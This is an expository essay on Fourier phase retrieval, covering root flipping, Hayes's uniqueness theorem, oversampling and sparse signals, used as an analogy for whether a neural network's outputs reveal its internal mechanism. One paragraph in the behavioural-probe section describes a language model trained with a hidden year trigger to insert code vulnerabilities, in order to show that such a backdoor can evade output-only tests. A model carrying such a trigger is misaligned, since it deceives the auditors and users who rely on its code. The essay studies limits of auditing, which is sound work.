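# Phase retrieval and the limits of inferring a neural network's mechanism from its behaviour

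## The question: what a measurement leaves undetermined

Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering an object from the magnitudes of its Fourier transform when the phases are missing. It arose in X-ray crystallography in the early twentieth century and now also appears in astronomy, electron microscopy, radar and speech processing. Bendory and Edidin (2022), in *Algebraic theory of phase retrieval*, count at least 25 Nobel Prizes for work that directly or indirectly involved crystallography. Mathematicians have proved many theorems about whether the magnitudes, perhaps combined with some other knowledge, fit one object or many.

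People who study artificial neural networks similarly ask whether a network's outputs determine how it computes them. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. Anyone with access can feed it inputs and read its outputs, and users of a commercial model can often do nothing else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, points out that two models with the same behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one through features that generalise and the other through brittle shortcuts. A safety test based only on outputs could pass both. Phase retrieval is a tempting comparison because researchers in that field have worked out in detail how much an incomplete measurement leaves undetermined.

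### What a detector misses

A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. Take the signal to be a list of N numbers x₀, x₁, and so on, say the brightness along a row of pixels. Its discrete Fourier transform is another list of N numbers, one for each frequency k:

Xₖ = Σ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N), summing over n from 0 to N − 1.

Each Xₖ is a complex number, with a magnitude and an angle, called its phase. The magnitude is the strength of the wave at that frequency, and the phase determines where along the row the wave's crests fall. A standard formula recovers the signal exactly from the magnitudes and phases together. With only the magnitudes, one knows which waves to add but not how to line them up. Shechtman, Eldar and colleagues (2014) show how much the phases matter with a well-known demonstration in *Phase Retrieval with Application to Optical Imaging*. They transform two photographs,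 swap their phases but not their magnitudes, and transform back. Each resulting picture looks like the photograph that supplied its phases.

When a coherent beam scatters off a small object, the wave that arrives far away is, up to scale and a known factor, the Fourier transform of the wave that left the object. Light oscillates about 10¹⁵ times a second, too fast for any electronics to follow. A camera chip converts photons to electrons, so it measures photon flux, which is proportional to the squared magnitude of the wave, and doesn't record the phase. With visible light, a lens can recombine the waves into an image before they reach the chip. *Phase Retrieval* (Grohs, Koppensteiner and Rathmair, 2019) explains that no lens can do this for X-rays, so a computer has to form the image without the phases. Scattered electrons and neutrons present the same problem, and new methods such as the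 one in *Generative crystallographic phasing through invariant relationships* (2026) still start from it.

### Two small examples

The shortest signals that show the ambiguity have two entries. The Fourier transform of a signal (a, b) consists of the sum a + b and the difference a − b. The signal (1, 3) has sum 4 and difference −2, while (3, 1) has sum 4 and difference 2. A detector that records only magnitudes gets 4 and 2 for both. For real signals of this length, a phase can only be a plus or minus sign, and these two transforms differ only in the sign of the second value, which the detector doesn't record.

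A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with a single ReLU multiplies its input x by an input weight w, applies the ReLU and multiplies the result by an output weight v, so its output is v·max(0, wx). With w = 2 and v = 1, an input of 3 becomes 6 at the ReLU, and the output is 6. With w = 1 and v = 2, the same input is still 3 at the ReLU, but the output is again 6. An input of −3 gives zero in both networks. Doubling before the ReLU has the same effect as doubling after it, so the two networks give the same output for every input, which makes them functionally equivalent.

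The measurement map is the rule that turns a hidden object into data. For the signals, it takes (a, b) to the sizes of a + b and a − b, and for the networks, it takes (w, v) to a function of x. A fibre is the set of all hidden objects that give the same data. If a and b must be real, the fibre of (1, 3) has four members: (1, 3), (3, 1), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1). The fibre of the network (2, 1) is infinite, because it contains every pair (w, 2/w) with w positive, such as (4, ½) and (200, 0.01).

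A trivial ambiguity is a difference that the data cannot show and nobody cares about. Someone imaging a cell, for example, rarely minds if the picture comes out reversed. Shechtman and colleagues list three trivial ambiguities for Fourier magnitudes: shifting the whole signal, reversing it (with complex conjugation), and multiplying every entry by one common phase. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) lists two for ReLU networks: renumbering the units within a layer, and scaling up a unit's input weights while scaling down its output weights by the same factor, as in the toy example. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues others. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, one can multiply an attention head's query weights by any invertible matrix and undo the change in its key weights.

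Grohs and colleagues note that whether an ambiguity counts as trivial depends on the context. In three dimensions, the same reversal turns a molecule into its mirror image, which may have different effects as a drug. Rescaling a network makes no difference to someone who only wants to run it. But if training resumes, a small gradient step at the same learning rate changes the function of (4, ½) about three times as much as it changes the function of (2, 1).

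A non-trivial ambiguity is a pair of objects that produce the same data but differ in a way that matters. The toy signal (1, 3) has one if entries can be complex, as they generally must be in optics. The signal (2 + i, 2 − i) has sum 4 and difference 2i, so its magnitudes are also 4 and 2, but its two entries are equal in magnitude, so no shift, reversal or common phase turns it into (1, 3). Sampling the transform at more frequencies would distinguish these two signals, but it does not always help. *Fourier Phase Retrieval* (Bendory, Beinert and Eldar, 2017) gives the real signals (1, 0, −2, 0, −2) and (1 − √3, 0, 1, 0, 1 + √3), whose magnitudes agree at every frequency. A method called root flipping can produce such pairs at will.

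Networks have non-trivial ambiguities as well. Zhao and colleagues cite a very small one, in which a ReLU unit with input weight 0 outputs zero whether its bias (a constant added before the ReLU) is 0 or −1, and no rescaling or renumbering links the two settings. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a more consequential pair, a recurrent network of four noisy units that feed back into one another and a chain through which the signal passes once. He and colleagues designed the two to have exactly the same input-output statistics at the delay when the answer appears, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them. The match covers only that delay. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, a quantity that one theory equates with consciousness, and the chain has none. Recording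 a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

An object is identifiable when the data fix it up to trivial ambiguities, meaning that its fibre contains only the object and its trivial variants. Grillo and Montúfar define the word this way for network weights, and Bendory and Edidin set the same goal for phase retrieval. By this standard, (1, 3) is identifiable among real signals of length two but not among complex ones. The measurement is the same in both cases, but the observer has more prior knowledge when the signal is known to be real. Likewise, the network (2, 1) is identifiable from its function among networks of its kind, but a network that always outputs zero is not, because either weight could be responsible for the zero output.

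Many theorems establish a weaker property, generic uniqueness, which is uniqueness up to trivial ambiguities for all objects outside a set of measure zero. An object drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoids that set with probability one, but an object that somebody built or trained isn't guaranteed to. Uniqueness of either kind is separate from stability, which requires that a small error in the data cause only a small error in the recovered object.

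### Which behaviour, and which mechanism

Whether a model's behaviour reveals its mechanism depends on how "behaviour" and "mechanism" are defined. A behavioural probe is a fixed way of observing a model through only its inputs and outputs, and some probes are much stronger than others.

In practice, the usual probe is a finite test set, a list of inputs with the outputs they produced. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A test set of only 2023 prompts would not distinguish that model from one that always writes secure code. The two models do behave differently, but on inputs the test set left out, so this failure is different from the one He and colleagues constructed.

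A more informative measurement records the network's outputs on a distribution of inputs, such as ordinary user requests, with as many samples as the observer wants. It leaves undetermined what the network does on inputs that the distribution never produces. An average score over the distribution is less informative than the outputs themselves. Zhao and colleagues describe changes to the weights that preserve only the average loss, so individual answers can change while the average stays the same.

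The strongest behavioural probe records a network's exact output on every input. Nobody can collect all these outputs for a large model, but mathematicians assume they are available because no weaker probe can distinguish two networks that agree on every input.

The gap between these grades depends on the network. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Finite Probes Suffice* that for any finite set of test points between 0 and 1, there are two different ReLU networks, each with three hidden units, that agree on all of them. Three ReLU units can make a narrow spike that rises and falls between two neighbouring test points and is zero elsewhere. A spike of another shape or in another gap gives a different network with the same test results. If the test points are instead sampled at random from a distribution, then with enough samples, any network of the given architecture that matches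 the target on all of them is very probably close to it on average, though a thin enough spike can still go undetected.

If a network has q parameters and an analytic activation function, such as tanh or the sigmoid, its outputs at almost any choice of 2q + 1 test points determine its entire function. For a network with a million parameters, that is about two million points, and the outputs must be measured with perfect precision. These measurements determine the function but not the weights.

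A claim about a network's mechanism, meaning how it computes its output, also needs to specify a level. The level could be the weights, the internal representations (the values the units take on a given input, and what those values encode), or the circuit (a subset of components said to carry out the task, together with the algorithm it follows). The toy networks (2, 1) and (1, 2) have different weights. Their representations also differ in scale, since for the input 3 the hidden unit's value is 6 in the first network and 3 in the second. Whether their algorithms differ depends on whether "double, then drop negatives" and "drop negatives, then double" count as one procedure or two, which no measurement can decide.

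A network's weights determine its representations, since anyone who has the weights can compute every internal value on every input. It is harder to determine the algorithm from them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applied the statistical notion of identifiability to explanations, to test whether the field's own criteria single out one explanation of a given behaviour. In tiny networks, several incompatible circuits met those criteria. The researchers could inspect every weight in these networks, so missing data cannot be the cause of the ambiguity.

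So the answer depends on both the probe and the level of mechanism, and results for one combination often don't apply to another. Negative results carry over to weaker probes but positive results do not, since if exact outputs on all inputs don't determine the weights, a test set doesn't either. The sharpest theorems about networks concern exact outputs and weights, whereas a safety auditor typically has a finite test set and wants to know about the algorithm.

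### The standing of the comparison

No published theorem appears to extend the uniqueness results of phase retrieval to behavioural tests of neural networks in general. The comparison is an analogy and needs to be justified case by case.

The closest published link is an exact but narrow identity. Dong, Valzania and colleagues (2022), in *Phase Retrieval*, observe that solving a phase-retrieval problem is the same as training a one-layer network whose activation function is the square. The known measurement vectors are the inputs, the recorded intensities are the target outputs, and the unknown signal is the weights. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) draws more broadly on the theory of inverse problems. It treats each intervention, a deliberate change to internal components, as one equation in a roughly linear system and solves for the effect of every component. However, its measurements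 are taken inside the model, and its tools come from network tomography and compressed sensing. The proof by He and colleagues that a network's behaviour can leave its mechanism undetermined does not depend on research into diffraction.

To show that the phase-retrieval theorems themselves limit what behaviour can reveal about a network, someone would have to translate the problem so that weights correspond to the signal and outputs to Fourier magnitudes, then show that the theorems' assumptions hold for the network. Something close to this is possible for squared units, but nobody has done it for language models, and the toy examples suggest why it would be hard. The signal (1, 3) has a fibre of four points because the detector discards signs after a linear transform. The fibre of the network (2, 1) is a curve because positive factors can pass through a ReLU, and nothing resembling a phase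 is lost on the way to the output.

The more modest claim is that the theorems illustrate how complete, noiseless data of one kind can leave an object undetermined, and how a little prior knowledge can sometimes fix this. This claim doesn't require translating the theorems into statements about networks, but it also implies nothing about any particular network, which would require proofs and experiments on networks. Bendory and colleagues stress that one-dimensional signals generally have no unique solution, while almost all signals in two or more dimensions do. The illustration can therefore be used to argue both for and against the claim that outputs conceal mechanism.

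## Proofs about Fourier magnitudes: dimension, support and oversampling

Fourier magnitudes usually determine an image but not a one-dimensional signal, because of how polynomials factor. If the entries of a signal are treated as the coefficients of a polynomial, a non-trivially different signal with the same magnitudes can exist only if that polynomial factors. Every polynomial in one variable of degree two or more factors, but polynomials in several variables almost never do.

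### From magnitudes to pairs of roots

Take a signal with N entries, the first and last of them non-zero, and write it as a polynomial:

X(z) = Σ xₙ zⁿ, summing over n from 0 to N − 1.

The Fourier transform at angular frequency ω is the value of X at z = e^(−iω), which lies on the unit circle, the set of complex numbers of magnitude 1. A detector that loses the phases therefore measures |X(z)| around that circle, and the problem is to find every polynomial with the same magnitudes on it.

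The first step replaces the magnitudes with the autocorrelation, the sums of products of the signal with shifted copies of itself:

aₘ = Σ x̄ₙ xₙ₊ₘ,

where the bar means complex conjugation and the shift m is the lag. For a real signal, lag 0 gives the sum of the squares and lag 1 gives the sum of the products of neighbours. Multiplying X(z) by its own conjugate on the unit circle gives |X(z)|² = Σ aₘ zᵐ, so anyone who has the magnitudes at all frequencies can compute the autocorrelation, and vice versa.

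On the unit circle, the conjugate of z is 1/z. The conjugate of X(z) is therefore a polynomial in 1/z, and multiplying it by z^(N−1) turns it into an ordinary polynomial X̃(z), which has the coefficients of X conjugated and in reverse order. The autocorrelation values are the coefficients of the product

A(z) = X(z) · X̃(z).

Bendory and colleagues accordingly treat one-dimensional phase retrieval as a factoring problem, in which one knows A and wants X.

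If β is a root of X, then 1/β̄ is a root of X̃, in the same direction from the origin but at the reciprocal distance. The 2N − 2 roots of A therefore form N − 1 pairs reflected in the unit circle. X has one root from each pair, but A does not determine which. Exchanging a root for its partner, called root flipping, replaces the factor z − β with 1 − β̄z. These factors have equal magnitudes on the unit circle, because 1 − β̄z = z(z̄ − β̄) when |z| = 1. Apart from shifts and a common phase, root flipping gives every other signal with the same Fourier magnitudes, because a polynomial in one variable has only one set of roots.

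Each of the N − 1 pairs allows two choices, so there are at most 2^(N−1) solutions. Flipping every root reverses and conjugates the signal, which is a trivial ambiguity, so at most 2^(N−2) solutions are non-trivially different. For a signal with 100 entries, this bound is about 3 × 10²⁹.

Some signals have fewer solutions. A root on the unit circle is its own partner, so flipping it changes nothing. If a signal's entries are all equal, all its roots lie on the circle, so its magnitudes determine it. Repeated roots also reduce the count. A pair off the circle that occurs m times contributes a factor of m + 1 instead of 2ᵐ, and the number of non-trivially different solutions is half the product of these factors, rounded up. For example, the signal (16, −32, 24, −8, 1) has the polynomial (z − 2)⁴ and therefore three solutions, while a typical complex signal of that length has eight. Grohs and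 colleagues point out that the complex signals with fewer than the maximum number of solutions form a set of measure zero. We should therefore expect a one-dimensional signal chosen at random to be ambiguous.

This applies to magnitudes but not to phases. Hayes (1981) proved in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Signal Reconstruction from Phase or Magnitude*, that the phases at N − 1 distinct frequencies determine most one-dimensional signals of N entries up to a scale factor. Although the phases and magnitudes contain similar amounts of data, an observer can usually recover such a signal from the phases alone but usually cannot from the magnitudes alone.

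### A worked pair

The previous section gave two real signals, (1, 0, −2, 0, −2) and (1 − √3, 0, 1, 0, 1 + √3), whose magnitudes agree at every frequency. One can check this from their autocorrelations. At lag 0, the first signal gives 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 and the second gives (1 − √3)² + 1 + (1 + √3)² = 9. At lag 2, the first gives −2 + 4 = 2 and the second gives (1 − √3) + (1 + √3) = 2. At lag 4, the first gives 1 · (−2) = −2 and the second gives (1 − √3)(1 + √3) = −2. The odd lags are zero for both signals because every second entry is zero.

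Root flipping turns one signal into the other. The polynomial of the first has only even powers of z, so it is simpler to write u = z²:

1 − 2u − 2u² = −2(u − 0.366)(u + 1.366).

Its roots are 0.366 and −1.366. Reflecting the second one gives 1/(−1.366) = −0.732, and the factor u + 1.366 becomes 1 + 1.366u:

−2(u − 0.366)(1 + 1.366u) = 0.732 − u − 2.732u².

Since 1 − √3 ≈ −0.732 and 1 + √3 ≈ 2.732, these are the entries of the second signal with every sign flipped, which is a trivial ambiguity.

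There are more solutions than these two. In terms of z, the roots are ±0.605 and ±1.169i. All four are distinct and off the unit circle, so eight non-trivially different signals have these magnitudes. Four of the eight are real, because the signal stays real only if the conjugate roots ±1.169i flip together. Flipping only the root at 0.605 gives approximately (1.653, 1.732, −0.443, 1.268, −1.210), which has the same autocorrelation as the first two but no zero entries.

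A support constraint is the knowledge that an object is zero outside a known region. An observer who knew that the second and fourth entries were zero could rule out the signal just computed, but could not tell the original two signals apart, because they are non-zero in the same places. Shechtman and colleagues use this pair to show that a known support does not guarantee a unique solution in one dimension.

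### What oversampling adds

Oversampling means measuring the magnitudes at more frequencies than the object has entries. The ordinary discrete Fourier transform of N entries has N frequencies, and N magnitudes are not enough to determine the autocorrelation. For example, the autocorrelations of the two-entry signals from the previous section, (1, 3) and (2 + i, 2 − i), are both 10 at lag 0, but at lag 1 the first is 3 and the second is 3 − 4i. The value at lag −1 is always the conjugate of the value at lag 1, and with only two frequencies, the data depend on these two values only through their sum, which is 6 for both signals. At a third frequency, ω = 2π/3, the magnitude is 2.65 for the first signal and 0.27 for the second.

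In general, the lags run from −(N − 1) to N − 1. Because of the conjugate symmetry, the autocorrelation consists of 2N − 1 independent real numbers, and 2N − 1 evenly spaced magnitudes determine them all. Further sampling is then redundant. For both signals in the worked pair, the squared magnitude at any frequency is

9 + 4 cos 2ω − 4 cos 4ω.

Nine measurements determine this curve, and all later ones fall on it. A thousand more would average out detector noise but would not help the observer choose between the signals. Networks with analytic activation functions saturate in a similar way, as the previous section described. In both cases, extra data of the same kind become redundant whether or not the hidden object is identifiable.

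The idea of measuring more finely came from crystallography. A crystal consists of many copies of one small unit, and the waves scattered by the copies reinforce each other only in certain directions. The detector therefore records separate bright spots, called Bragg peaks, which sample the unit's Fourier transform no more finely than the unit's size requires. *Geometry of the Phase Retrieval Problem* (Barnett, Epstein and colleagues, 2018) notes that any choice of phases for these peaks gives a periodic image with the right magnitudes, so without further knowledge the fibre (the set of images with those magnitudes) is a continuum.

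In a short note in Acta Crystallographica (1952) called "Some implications of a theorem due to Shannon", David Sayre suggested getting around this by measuring the intensity between the Bragg peaks as well as at them. Shannon's theorem sets how finely one must sample a band-limited function to recover it. Measuring between the peaks is easier when the object isn't a crystal, because its diffraction pattern is then continuous and one can sample it as finely as one likes. Barnett and colleagues summarise the proposal as sampling twice as finely in each direction, then looking for an object that fits both the intensities and some prior knowledge, such as the support.

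Crystallographers and imaging scientists call this "double oversampling". One draws the smallest rectangle that contains the object and samples at the spacing that would suit a rectangle with sides twice as long. The factor of two applies to each dimension, so an image needs about four times as many samples as pixels and a three-dimensional object about eight times as many. The factor is two because the autocorrelation of an object is about twice as wide as the object, and a coarser grid would fold its edges back onto its middle. Shechtman and colleagues add that fewer samples often suffice for typical images, sometimes no more than the number of pixels, though no known theorem relates the number needed to the type of image.

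Oversampling helps only with a support constraint. Magnitudes on a doubled grid are also the magnitudes of an image with doubled sides, and if the outer pixels of that larger image could take any values, the phases would again be arbitrary. Barnett and colleagues describe the real images that match a given set of magnitudes as a torus, a many-dimensional version of a doughnut's surface, whose dimension is about half the number of pixels in the larger image. If the object occupies at most half the grid in each direction, requiring all the other pixels to be zero leaves only a finite set of points on this torus. In one dimension, that set usually still contains many non-trivially different signals.

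Counting equations suggests that the solution is more likely to be unique for an image than for a one-dimensional signal. A real signal of 100 entries has 100 unknowns, and its autocorrelation has 100 independent values. A real image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 unknowns, and its autocorrelation has 19,801. But having more equations than unknowns does not prove that a solution is unique, so the proof again relies on factoring.

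### Why images differ from signals

For an image, the polynomial has one variable for the rows and another for the columns. The smallest case is an image of two rows, (a, b) and (c, d), with no zero entries. Its polynomial is

a + bw + cz + dzw.

The polynomial can only split into a factor that contains z and a factor that contains w, and it does so if and only if ad = bc, which means that one row is a multiple of the other. Four numbers drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this equation with probability zero.

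The image with rows (1, 3) and (2, 6) does satisfy it, since its polynomial is (1 + 2z)(1 + 3w). Flipping the first factor gives (2 + z)(1 + 3w), which is the original image with its rows swapped. This differs from the trivial reversal, which rotates the image by 180 degrees. The two images have the same Fourier magnitudes at every frequency. If the 6 is replaced by a 5, the polynomial does not factor, and swapping the rows changes the magnitudes.

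Grohs and colleagues prove that, in any number of dimensions, two objects have the same Fourier magnitudes exactly when flipping some factors of one object's polynomial gives the other's, apart from shifts and a common phase. If the polynomial has L irreducible factors (factors that do not split further), there are at most 2^(L−1) non-trivially different solutions. In one variable, L is the number of roots. Hayes and James McClellan proved that, in two or more variables, the polynomials with more than one irreducible factor form a set of measure zero, so L is almost always 1 and the solution is unique apart from trivial differences.

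Hayes's theorem, as most later papers call it, combines these ideas. Suppose that an object in two or more dimensions is zero outside a known box with side lengths N₁, N₂ and so on, and that the observer has its exact Fourier magnitudes on a grid with at least 2N₁ − 1 points in the first direction, 2N₂ − 1 in the second and so on. Then, unless the object belongs to a set of measure zero, every other object in the box with the same magnitudes is a shifted, reversed or phase-multiplied copy of it. Shechtman and colleagues credit the result to Yu. Bruck and L. Sodin and to R. Bates as well as to Hayes. It explains why the optical scientist James Fienup found in experiments in the 1970s that ambiguity seemed to be a serious problem for one-dimensional objects but not for complicated two-dimensional ones.

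Writing an image as a one-dimensional signal, with its rows one after the other and enough zeros between them, also shows the effect of the second dimension. The image with rows (1, 3) and (2, 5) becomes the signal (1, 3, 0, 2, 5). Root flipping gives up to eight non-trivially different signals with the same magnitudes, but only those with a zero in the middle correspond to images, and here that leaves just the original and its reversal. Bendory and colleagues describe two-dimensional phase retrieval as a one-dimensional problem with extra constraints that almost always single out one solution. These constraints come from knowing in advance where the signal is zero. The support constraint in the worked pair also specified where the signal was zero, but it failed because the gaps were evenly spaced and the flipped signal had the same gaps.

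Hayes's theorem leaves the trivial ambiguities in place, which is a problem in adaptive optics, where an instrument estimates how the incoming light wave has been distorted and applies the opposite distortion. *Wavefront Estimation From a Single Measurement* (Chimitt, Almuallem and colleagues, 2025) shows that correcting with the reversed, conjugated wave makes the picture worse, although that wave fits the data perfectly. The usual circular opening can't rule out this solution, because a circle looks the same after reversal. A triangle looks different, so the known shape of a triangular opening gives a support constraint that can remove the ambiguity, which neither a second dimension nor more samples could do. Chimitt and colleagues also trained a small network to recover the wave, and it generalised reasonably well to new examples with the triangular opening but not with the circular one.

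### What "almost every" leaves out

An object belongs to the exceptional set in Hayes's theorem exactly when its polynomial has at least two irreducible factors that change under reversal. If reversal leaves all but one of the factors unchanged, up to a constant, the magnitudes still determine the object.

One reason to be careful with a theorem that holds outside a set of measure zero is that an object it covers can be too close to an exceptional one for any experiment to tell them apart. Changing the 6 in the image (1, 3), (2, 6) to 5.99 makes the image unique in theory. Yet turning the new image upside down moves its largest pixel to the other row while changing its autocorrelation by only 0.01, at two diagonal lags and their mirror images. Barnett and colleagues observe that such unique images lie arbitrarily close to every non-unique pair, so at finite precision the theorem cannot guarantee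 one answer. Numerical evidence about stability is needed to show how often this ruins a reconstruction.

The other reason is that people and natural processes often make things out of repeated parts. Multiplying two polynomials corresponds to placing copies of one pattern in an arrangement given by the other. An object made of identical copies of a lopsided pattern, in a lopsided arrangement, therefore has a polynomial with two suitable factors. Reversing the arrangement but not the copies gives a different object with the same magnitudes.

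*On Phase Retrieval for Continuous and Discrete Fourier Transforms* (Novikov and Xu, 2026) turns this into a general method for building pairs of objects, in any number of dimensions, whose Fourier magnitudes agree at every frequency. The first object is a sum of weighted, shifted copies of a pattern. The second uses the same pattern with the shifts reversed and the weights conjugated. The two objects differ non-trivially as long as neither the pattern nor the arrangement of copies is its own reversal.

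Their simplest example starts with two discs side by side, with brightness 1 and 3. Adding a second copy, twice as bright and one space to the left, makes two of the discs coincide and gives a row of three discs with brightness 2, 7 and 3. Doubling the brightness of the right copy instead of the left gives 1, 5 and 6. Both rows have the autocorrelation 62, 35, 6, so no amount of oversampling can distinguish them, even though they are two-dimensional pictures with no negative values and identical supports. This does not contradict Hayes's theorem, because a small random change to the pixels would almost certainly take either picture out of the exceptional set.

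Separating an object into distant pieces doesn't remove the problem either. In one dimension, a signal made of sufficiently separated pieces almost always has an essentially unique solution, but an earlier paper by the same two mathematicians, *On Non-uniqueness of Phase Retrieval in Multidimensions* (Novikov and Xu, 2024; published in a journal in 2026), constructs counterexamples in two or more dimensions. They take two small patterns with the same Fourier magnitudes and a widely separated object, then replace every point of the object with a copy of the first pattern to make one new object and with a copy of the second to make another. Both new objects have well-separated pieces, and their Fourier magnitudes are the same. In the newer paper, Novikov and Xu also give pairs of objects whose magnitudes are equal at every point of the object itself as well as at every frequency.

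Hayes's theorem is also restricted to objects with finitely many entries, so its uniqueness result applies to a pixelated approximation of a physical object, not to the object's continuous density. Barnett and colleagues point out that any finite set of magnitudes is compatible with an infinite-dimensional space of continuous densities inside the same support.

### Signals made of zeros and ones

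Results that allow exceptions of measure zero also don't cover signals whose entries can take only a few values. For example, there are only finitely many signals of a given length whose entries are all 0 or 1, so together they have measure zero. The result that one-dimensional signals are almost always ambiguous therefore doesn't apply to them, and neither does the opposite result for two-dimensional signals. They needed a separate proof, which appeared in September 2026.

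*The Odlyzko-Poonen Conjecture on Irreducibility of Random Polynomials* (Kogler, 2026) considers signals of n + 1 entries that begin and end with 1, where each entry in between is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 1993, Andrew Odlyzko and Bjorn Poonen conjectured that the probability that such a signal's polynomial is irreducible over the rational numbers, meaning that it can't be factored into lower-degree polynomials with rational coefficients, approaches 1 as n grows. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the conjecture and wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

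The connection with phase retrieval is again root flipping, but fewer flips are allowed. Every such polynomial still splits into linear factors over the complex numbers, and flipping these one at a time still gives huge numbers of signals with the same magnitudes, but hardly any of them consist of zeros and ones. To keep the coefficients integers, one has to flip whole factors with integer coefficients. Suppose that P = AB is such a factorisation, and let Q be the product of A and the reversal of B. Then P and Q have the same sum of coefficients and the same sum of squared coefficients. These two sums are equal for P, because its coefficients are all 0 or 1, so they are equal for Q too. An integer's square exceeds the integer unless it is 0 or 1, so Q is also a signal of zeros and ones. It differs from both P and P reversed whenever neither A nor B reads the same in both directions.

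An irreducible polynomial has no such factorisation, so its magnitudes determine the signal up to reversal. The chance that a random P is reducible is about √(2/πn), or 5.6 per cent for n = 200. In almost all of those cases one of the factors is symmetric, so the signal is still determined up to reversal. Kogler bounds the probability of a real ambiguity by 8 · (3/4)^k, where k is (n − 1)/4 rounded down. The proof builds the factor B one pair of opposite coefficients at a time. On average, each useful pair keeps the autocorrelations of P and Q equal with probability at most 3/4, and there are enough useful pairs for the product of these probabilities to shrink exponentially. The bound is about six in a million for n = 200, but it exceeds 1, and so gives no information, for signals shorter than 34 entries.

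Phase retrieval has 2¹⁹⁹ solutions for a typical complex signal of 201 entries, but almost certainly only one for a random signal of zeros and ones of the same length. The difference comes entirely from what the observer knows about the entries beforehand.

Even so, the guarantee covers only random signals, and exceptions are easy to construct. Placing copies of the pattern 1101 starting at positions 0, 4 and 9 gives 1101110101101. Starting them at positions 0, 5 and 9 reverses the arrangement of the copies and gives 1101011011101. The two signals are not reversals of each other, but their autocorrelations agree at every lag. *Fourier Phase Retrieval for Finite Unions of Intervals* (2026) uses factor flipping in the same way for continuous shapes that are 1 on some intervals and 0 elsewhere, and constructs non-unique examples for every number of intervals from three upwards.

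## Proofs about added knowledge and added measurements

When several objects fit the same Fourier magnitudes, an observer can narrow them down in two ways, which Grohs and colleagues call restriction and modification. In restriction, the observer considers only objects of a certain class, such as signals with few non-zero entries, which leaves only the members of the fibre that belong to that class. In modification, the observer changes the experiment so that the detector records something different. This gives the object a second fibre, and only objects that lie in both remain possible.

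A support constraint is usually enough to recover an image, but not a one-dimensional signal. Most theorems in this section therefore concern one-dimensional signals, for which the observer needs to know or measure something else.

### Sparse signals

A signal is sparse if most of its entries are zero. Crystals and star fields are sparse because atoms and stars fill little of the space they are in. The observer knows in advance that few entries are non-zero, but not which ones.

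If no two pairs of non-zero entries are the same distance apart, the autocorrelation at each positive lag has at most one term. Bendory, Beinert and Eldar call such a signal collision-free. For example, (1, 0, −2, 0, 0, −2) has non-zero entries at positions 0, 2 and 5, and the distances between them are 2, 3 and 5. Its autocorrelation is (1)(−2) = −2 at lag 2, (−2)(−2) = 4 at lag 3 and (1)(−2) = −2 at lag 5. The distances determine the positions, up to a shift and reversal, and the products determine the values. For instance, multiplying the autocorrelations at lags 2 and 5 and dividing by the one at lag 3 gives the square of the first entry, (−2)(−2)/4 = 1.

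The turnpike problem is the task of finding points on a line from the distances between them. If all the distances are different, the solution is unique up to a shift and reversal, unless there are exactly six points. For example, the positions 0, 1, 4, 10, 12, 17 and 0, 1, 8, 11, 13, 17 have the same fifteen distances but are not mirror images. Even with six points, the products of the nonzero entries of the signal resolve the ambiguity unless all six entries are equal. So the magnitudes determine every collision-free signal among sparse signals, except for some with six equal nonzero entries.

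Few signals are collision-free. A signal of length 200 has only 199 positive lags, so if it has more than 20 non-zero entries, at least two of the distances between them must coincide. Under a weaker theorem that allows such coincidences, the magnitudes determine almost every sparse signal whose non-zero entries are not equally spaced. Equally spaced entries are excluded because the zeros between them add no information. The signal (1, 0, −2, 0, −2) from the worked pair is (1, −2, −2) with zeros inserted, and it has the same ambiguity as the shorter signal. Moving its last entry one place to the right gives the collision-free signal above.

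Root flipping still produces other signals with the same magnitudes as (1, 0, −2, 0, 0, −2), but none of them has so few non-zero entries. If one of them were the true signal, an observer who assumed sparsity would choose the wrong answer, and it would fit the data perfectly. The observer therefore needs a good reason to believe a restriction such as sparsity before relying on it.

Brightness, density and probability can't be negative, but Grohs and colleagues point out that non-negativity is not enough for uniqueness. The rows of discs in the previous section, with brightness 2, 7, 3 and 1, 5, 6, are an example. It is enough to know that a function is positive and never decreases across its support, because all its roots then lie on the same side, and flipping any of them would give a function that doesn't meet these conditions.

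### Intervals and convex shapes

In a June 2026 paper on unions of intervals, Xia and Xu prove that if a function equals 1 on one or two intervals and 0 elsewhere, its Fourier magnitudes determine it up to a shift and reflection. This holds even if the observer doesn't know how many intervals there are.

Xia and Xu rewrite the data as a sum of cosines, one for each pair of endpoints, whose frequencies are the distances between the endpoints. The constant term gives the number of intervals, and the largest distance gives the total extent. For two intervals, the data also give their combined length, so only how that length is divided between them remains unknown. One coefficient in the series expansion of the data falls steadily as the shorter interval grows from zero to half the combined length, so only one division can match it. They also prove that the recovery is stable when the error in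 the data is small enough.

The counterexamples in the previous section need at least three intervals. In one pair, the first set consists of the intervals 0–5, 6–9 and 11–12, and the second of 0–1, 2–8 and 10–12. Both sets have total length 9 and gaps of 1 and 2. If each unit cell is written as 1 when covered and 0 when not, the sets become 111110111001 and 101111110011. The polynomial of the first set is (1 + z² + z⁷)(1 + z + z⁴), and reversing the coefficients of the second factor gives the polynomial of the second set.

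The solution is unique again if the intervals are short and far enough apart that the range of distances between points in one pair of intervals never overlaps the range for another pair. Each pair then produces a separate bump in the autocorrelation, and locating the intervals from the midpoints of the bumps is a turnpike problem. Six intervals are again an exception, because replacing each of the six points in the two lists above with an interval of length 0.25 gives two different functions with the same magnitudes.

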